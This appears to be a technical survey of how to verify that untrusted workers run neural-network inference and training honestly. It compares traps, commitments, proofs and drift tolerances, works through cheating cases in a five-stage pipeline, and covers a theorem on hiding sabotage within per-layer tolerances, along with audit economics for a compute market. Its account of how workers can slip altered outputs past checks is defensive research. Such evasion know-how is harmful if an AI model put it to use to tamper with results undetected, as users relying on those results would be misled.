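A verifier must decide which computations to check, how to keep the worker from changing its evidence later, and how close a result must be to the reference. Planting traps is one way to choose the computations, commitments and proofs keep the evidence from changing, and measuring drift is a way to judge whether a result is close enough. Because these methods serve different purposes, a verifier can use several at once, and most of the systems described so far do.

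| Check | Which computations | What fixes the evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ringers | Planted keys | Nothing | Exact |
| Kuehne-Schlinkert's gradient audit | A planted batch in each round | Nothing | Tolerance |
| ReplayAudit | A sample of training steps | Commitment | Exact |
| TAO | Any result that a challenger reruns | Commitment | Tolerance |
| SENTINEL | Everything | Nothing (trusted machines see all the data) | Tolerance |
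| FlashProve | Every answer the provider proves | Proof | Exact |
| FlashProve-Next | Random blocks of a computation | Proof | Tolerance |

The choice of computations determines how likely the verifier is to examine a false result, and the verdict determines how likely it is to recognize one. Suppose a worker falsifies a share c of its results, the verifier checks m of them at random, and each check recognizes a false result with probability d. The worker then escapes with probability

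(1 − cd)ᵐ

With d = 1, this is the escape formula for traps. For c = 5 percent and 100 checks, the worker escapes 0.6 percent of the time if d is 1, and 1 percent if d is 0.9. But if the false results are so close to the right ones that d is 0.1, the worker escapes 61 percent of the time. More checks can make up for a low d unless it is zero.

Traps work even if the worker hasn't committed to any evidence, as long as the worker can't recognize them. Wang and colleagues expect some workers to watch the timing of messages for signs that a request is a check. Watching the timing doesn't help a worker if the verifier draws its sample after the worker has made its commitment.

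### A sampled commitment with a tolerance

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, combine a random sample, a commitment and a tolerance. Their system, AFTUNE, is for clients who pay a company to fine-tune and run a model whose weights the company keeps secret. It divides the model into blocks of consecutive layers, and training also into blocks of consecutive steps. A check works like this:

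1. The provider runs the model on ordinary GPUs. It saves the data at the edges of each block and sends the client a hash of each piece.
2. When the client has all the hashes, it picks some blocks at random.
3. A secure area inside one of the provider's processors loads a chosen block and checks that the saved data matches the hashes exactly.
4. The secure area recomputes the block from its saved input. It accepts the block if the relative difference between its own output and the saved output is within the tolerance.

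The client does not trust the provider, which supplies the hashes, but each block's output is the next block's input, so the two blocks share one hash. If the provider invents a block's input, it must also have computed the previous block wrongly, and checking that block would show it. The chain ends at two things the provider cannot invent: the client's own data and the original model, whose hash the provider published beforehand.

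For a model with 8 billion parameters, answering a request took 4 to 14 percent longer with AFTUNE, and the provider had to store 1 to 4 megabytes per request. Checking one block took 6 to 13 seconds. Training took 18 to 36 percent longer.

A client that checks only a sample of blocks is more likely to miss cheating that affects few of them. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5 percent of the blocks would give the client a 99.3 percent chance of catching a provider that skipped half of the training steps. If the provider changed a tenth of the weights at a single point in training, only one block would be wrong, and the client would have to check half of all blocks for an even chance of finding it.

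### Five cases in one pipeline

Suppose a language model runs in five stages, held by workers A, B, C, D and E, and handles 10,000 requests a day. The verifier is considering four checks:

- **Traps.** Each worker gets 100 planted inputs a day, and its activations must match the stored ones exactly.
- **Committed exact replay.** Each worker signs hashes of the activations it receives and sends. The verifier then picks 100 requests at random and replays each stage from the input that its worker received. The results must match exactly.
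- **Proofs.** Each worker proves its stage for every request, using integer arithmetic.
- **Committed drift check.** The verifier does the same as in the exact replay, but accepts a drift of up to 1 percent.

In the first case, C skips 5 percent of requests and sends old activations instead. Its chance of getting through 100 traps undetected is 0.6 percent, and its chance with 100 replays is about the same. The tolerance makes no practical difference, because activations from another request are far from the right ones. If the workers have to provide proofs, C has none for the 500 requests it skipped, so the verifier learns exactly which ones they were. But a proof takes dozens of times as much computation as the work itself, and 100 replays would almost certainly catch C anyway.

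Suppose C handles every request with its weights compressed to 4 bits. Nearly all its activations change, so it fails the first trap and the first exact replay. It can't produce a valid proof either, because the proof has to use the agreed weights. The drift check should also catch this. Karvonen and colleagues recognized 4-bit weights from the activations of two to four tokens, but they compressed the whole model. Compressing a single stage changes the final activations less, so the verifier should measure the drift at the end of C's stage.

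In the third case, sabotage, C slightly alters ten of the 10,000 requests, all of them about one company's shares. Only proofs expose all ten. If none of the traps mention that company, C passes them all. Each altered request has a 1 percent chance of being among the 100 replays, so the verifier has about a 10 percent chance of replaying at least one. To raise this to 99 percent, it would have to replay 37 percent of all requests. When an altered request is replayed, an exact comparison reveals any change, but the drift check accepts changes of less than 1 percent.

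Averaging can hide rare changes too. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that made a model choose at random between its two most likely tokens 1 percent of the time. For their 30-billion-parameter model, comparing the average Token-DiFR score over all tokens with honest results from several GPU setups did not reveal the bug. When they counted only the very largest scores, they could detect it with 10,000 tokens.

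In the fourth case, B sends corrupted activations, and C processes them correctly. C passes its traps because their inputs come from the verifier, not B. This clears C, but the verifier learns nothing about the corrupted request. If that request is in the sample, both kinds of replay start from what C received, so C passes and B fails. Proofs also distinguish B from C if each proof starts from the previous stage's committed output, as the single-layer proofs do in *Range-Arithmetic* (2025), a proof system for neural networks. The client must then check all five workers' proofs, because a valid proof from E shows only that E did its part correctly.

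Finally, suppose C is honest but has a different type of GPU from the verifier. It fails nearly every trap and every exact replay, just as it did with compressed weights, so the verifier cannot use these checks to distinguish an honest volunteer from a cheat unless it reproduces C's rounding. C can still give a valid proof if it runs the integer version of the model, and it passes the drift check if the verifier set the tolerance to allow for that type of GPU.

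An honest worker's software can cause more drift than its GPU. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that offered the same 8-billion-parameter model, comparing about 500,000 tokens from each with their own copy. Two services were close to the number format they advertised. The other three deviated more, but two of them used an older template for turning a conversation into a prompt, which probably explains much of their deviation. Drift shows that a worker did something different from the verifier, but someone still has to find out whether the worker was dishonest.

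| | Traps | Committed exact replay | Proofs | Committed drift check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C skips 5% of requests | 99.4% chance of catching C | 99.4% chance of catching C | C has no proof for 500 requests | 99.4% chance of catching C |
| C uses 4-bit weights | C fails at once | C fails at once | C has no valid proofs | C fails within a few tokens |
| C slightly alters 10 selected requests | C passes unless traps resemble them | 10% chance of catching C | C has no valid proof for the 10 | At most 10%, and none if the change is within the tolerance |
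| B corrupts a request, C is honest | C passes, but the corruption goes unnoticed | B fails and C passes, if the request is in the sample | C has a valid proof and B does not | B fails and C passes, if the request is in the sample and the change exceeds the tolerance |
| C is honest, with a different GPU | False alarm | False alarm, unless the verifier reproduces C's rounding | C passes | C passes, if the tolerance allows for its GPU |
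| Extra computation | About 2% with fresh traps | About 1%, plus hashing | Dozens of times the original | About 1%, plus hashing |
| Reference needed | Stored activations for each stage | Weights, each worker's inputs, and the same rounding | A commitment to the right weights | Weights, each worker's inputs, and a measured tolerance |
| Attribution | The worker that failed its trap | The worker whose stage does not match | The worker without a valid proof | The worker whose stage drifts too far |

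Traps take twice as much computation as replays here because the verifier must compute the answers and the workers must also process the traps.

### Why small errors need not stay small

A drift check accepts B's change if it is within the tolerance. *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) proves that the final answer may not be nearly right even if every stage is.

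In Zamir's setting, the verifier recomputes each layer fᵢ from the activations ŷᵢ₋₁ that the worker reported for the previous layer. It accepts the result ŷᵢ if no activation is off by more than δ:

max |ŷᵢ − fᵢ(ŷᵢ₋₁)| ≤ δ

If δ is 0, each layer has only one acceptable result for a given input, so exact checks of every layer guarantee the final answer. If δ is above 0, each layer has a range of acceptable results, and the worker can choose the one that does the most damage in later layers.

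Zamir shows how bad this can get by adding a few extra neurons to each layer of an arbitrary network. In a correct run these neurons are always zero, so the network's outputs don't change. But each layer doubles their values, and the last layer scales them and adds them to the output. Suppose the network has 20 layers, its outputs lie between −20 and 20, and the tolerance δ is 0.001. A worker sets one of the extra neurons to 0.001 in the first layer. After 18 doublings it has grown to 262. The last layer multiplies it by about 0.15 and adds the result, 40, to the output, which is enough to move the output from one end of its range to the other. The worker passes every check because the error in the first layer is within the tolerance and every later layer is computed correctly.

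In general, let g be the factor by which each layer multiplies the extra neurons, k the number of layers and R the largest possible output. The last layer then needs a weight of

M = 2R / (δgᵏ⁻²)

In the example, M is 0.15, an ordinary size for a weight. For any tolerance, there is a network that behaves the same as the original but lets a worker produce any output between −R and R.

The theorem is about networks built this way. A volunteer who runs a stage of a well-known public model did not build it and may find no such weakness in it. Zamir replies that in many uses of proofs, the provider builds the model and then commits to it. Tests of the model's behavior would not reveal the extra neurons, because those neurons never affect a correct run.

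For a public model, the theorem still means that the tolerance alone guarantees nothing about the output. The verifier would also need to know how much a stage can enlarge a difference in its input. If each of five stages enlarges it at most L times and adds at most δ of its own, the final error is at most

δ(1 + L + L² + L³ + L⁴)

This is about 7 times δ for L = 1.2, which may be acceptable, but more than 11,000 times δ for L = 10, which is useless. Measuring honest machines is not enough to determine L, because rounding errors point in roughly random directions, while a saboteur can pick the direction in which errors grow fastest.

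The theorem also does not apply to protocols that track how errors carry over from one check to the next. Zamir notes that an approximate version of sum-check does this.

The result also complicates attribution. Replaying each stage from the input it received keeps the verifier from blaming C for B's corruption, but it also means that the verifier accepts each worker's small error and treats that worker's output as the correct input for the next stage. To get some protection against accumulated errors as well as attribution, the verifier can also compare the final output with a full replay from the prompt. If the output is far off but every stage is within its tolerance, the verifier can tell that the answer is wrong but not which worker is responsible.

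### No safe tolerance for 16-bit activations

Jin and colleagues tested how much room real models leave for such changes, using two language models and two image models. They measured how far the activations recomputed by the secure area differed from those of an honest GPU. Then they looked for the smallest changes to the activations that would alter the model's prediction.

With bfloat16 (BF16) numbers, the range of differences that honest workers produce often met or overlapped the range of changes that can alter the answer. Suppose honest differences go up to 2 percent, and a carefully chosen change of 1 percent can alter the answer. Any tolerance of 1 percent or more accepts the harmful change, and any tolerance below 2 percent rejects some honest workers, so no tolerance avoids both errors.

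With 32-bit numbers, the honest differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller and stayed well below even the smallest harmful change. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32 bits for checking answers. This is a demanding requirement for providers, because 32-bit numbers take twice as much memory as 16-bit ones.

Their tests compared GPUs with an ordinary processor, so two GPUs of similar design might agree more closely and leave less room for harmful changes. Smaller blocks also help because rounding errors build up over fewer layers. A provider also has little time to find a harmful change while a client is waiting for an answer. Jin and colleagues regard this time limit as a practical obstacle for attackers, not a guarantee.

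Training was less of a problem, because planting a backdoor or making a model misclassify a chosen example required changing the weights by far more than they differed between honest machines, even in bfloat16. A verifier can therefore find a workable tolerance for weights, but not for activations.

An activation-drift check that tolerates bfloat16 rounding is still useful against model substitution but protects only weakly against sabotage. It works against substitution because 4-bit weights change the activations much more than rounding does.

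Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spots of Detection*, measured how often four drift checks accept honest runs of language models with 27 to 31 billion parameters:

| Check | Qwen | Muse | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Activation-DiFR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TAO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SENTINEL, adapted from training | 12.2% | 97.8% | 28.9% |

SENTINEL is the only one of the four that does not recompute the request. Its low figures for Qwen and Gemma are a reason not to use it for answering requests, but they are little evidence of how well it works in training, which Dolatabadi and colleagues designed it for. Shi and colleagues also found that deviations small enough to pass as honest variation can spoil an answer without the check identifying the worker responsible.

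### Making cheating unprofitable

A check that misses some cheating can still deter workers who only want to make money. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, work out how good such a check has to be. They propose the Open Inference Market, where people would rent out their idle GPUs to answer requests to language models. The market holds back each payment for seven days. After a worker returns its result and both sides sign a receipt, a newly published random number determines whether the market audits that job. A worker caught cheating loses its deposit and all the payments still held back.

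Let g be what a worker gains by cheating on one job, mainly the electricity it saves. The market audits the job with probability p, and the audit recognizes cheating with probability d. If the worker has a deposit B and unpaid earnings E, it loses B + E with probability pd. Its expected profit from cheating is g − pd(B + E), which is zero or less if

p·d·(B + E) ≥ g

Suppose a worker does 2,000 jobs a day and earns one credit for each. After a week it has 14,000 credits at stake. If cheating on a job saves at most one credit, d is 0.9 and there is no deposit, the audit rate p must be at least 1/(0.9 × 14,000), or one job in 12,600, which is about one audit every six days. Lin and Zhang double the rate for safety, to about one every three days. A worker with ten times as many jobs has ten times as much to lose, so the market can audit its jobs at a tenth of the rate, which keeps the number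 of audits per day the same.

New workers have no earnings at stake yet, so the market audits their first job and then gradually lowers the audit rate. A worker with 2,000 jobs a day goes through about 21 audits before it has a full week's earnings at stake. A banned worker that returns under a new name goes through the same process, so a new identity is much less useful than it would be against a simple blacklist.

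False alarms limit how often the market can audit. Let f be the probability that an audit wrongly flags an honest job. An honest worker then loses its unpaid earnings E with probability pf on each job, an average loss of pfE. If it earns r per job and is willing to lose at most a share ε of its income this way, the market needs

pfE ≤ εr

To deter cheating without a deposit, it also needs pdE ≥ g. Write the gain g as γr, where γ is the share of the payment that a cheater saves. Dividing the first condition by the second gives

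f/d ≤ ε/γ

The audit rate and the earnings at stake both cancel out. If the market withholds payments for longer, it can audit less often, but each false alarm then costs an honest worker more. A poor check therefore remains unusable no matter how the market sets its rules.

Lin and Zhang set γ to 1 as a cautious upper limit, since honest work has to pay more than it costs. If d is 0.9 and honest workers accept a loss of 1 percent, f can be at most 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9 percent. If f is 1 percent, even the lowest audit rate that deters cheating would cost honest workers 1.1 percent of their income. If f is 0.1 percent, that loss falls to 0.11 percent, and audits could be up to nine times as frequent as necessary before the loss reached 1 percent.

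An exact-match test fails this condition badly if workers have different GPUs, because it flags nearly all honest work from an unfamiliar machine. SVIP flags up to 3 percent of honest answers, which is also too many if a single alarm costs a worker its earnings. Karvonen and colleagues scored their methods at false-alarm rates of up to 1 percent, which is at the limit, so a market would need a stricter threshold or more tokens per audit.

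Someone also has to show that the false-alarm rate, f, is low enough. Lin and Zhang sent 16 requests without random token choice to BeeNet, a small live network of this kind, and each of the two models gave identical answers every time. They say this is too few requests to estimate f. It would take about 330 audits of honest machines in a row without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that f is below 0.9 percent, and the test would have to cover each type of GPU in the network.

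The assumption about γ can also fail. An owner earns $0.056 per million tokens at BeeNet's prices, but a graphics card that handles one request at a time uses $0.078 of electricity to generate that many, according to Lin and Zhang's figures. Cheating would then save 1.4 times the payment, and the limit on f would fall to 0.65 percent. Cards that process many requests together use far less electricity per token and do not have this problem.

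The condition also treats d as a single number, although d depends on how the worker cheats. An audit may detect 4-bit weights almost every time but almost never detect a change within its tolerance. If d is 1 percent for some kind of cheating, the market has to audit 90 times as often as it would if d were 90 percent, and f can be no higher than 0.01 percent.

A worker that produces a million tokens a day at BeeNet's prices has about 39 cents at stake after a week. The threat of losing that is enough to stop it from cheating to save a tiny fraction of a cent in electricity per job. But it will not stop the worker from sabotaging an answer if someone offers it $100 to do so, even if the market audits every job.
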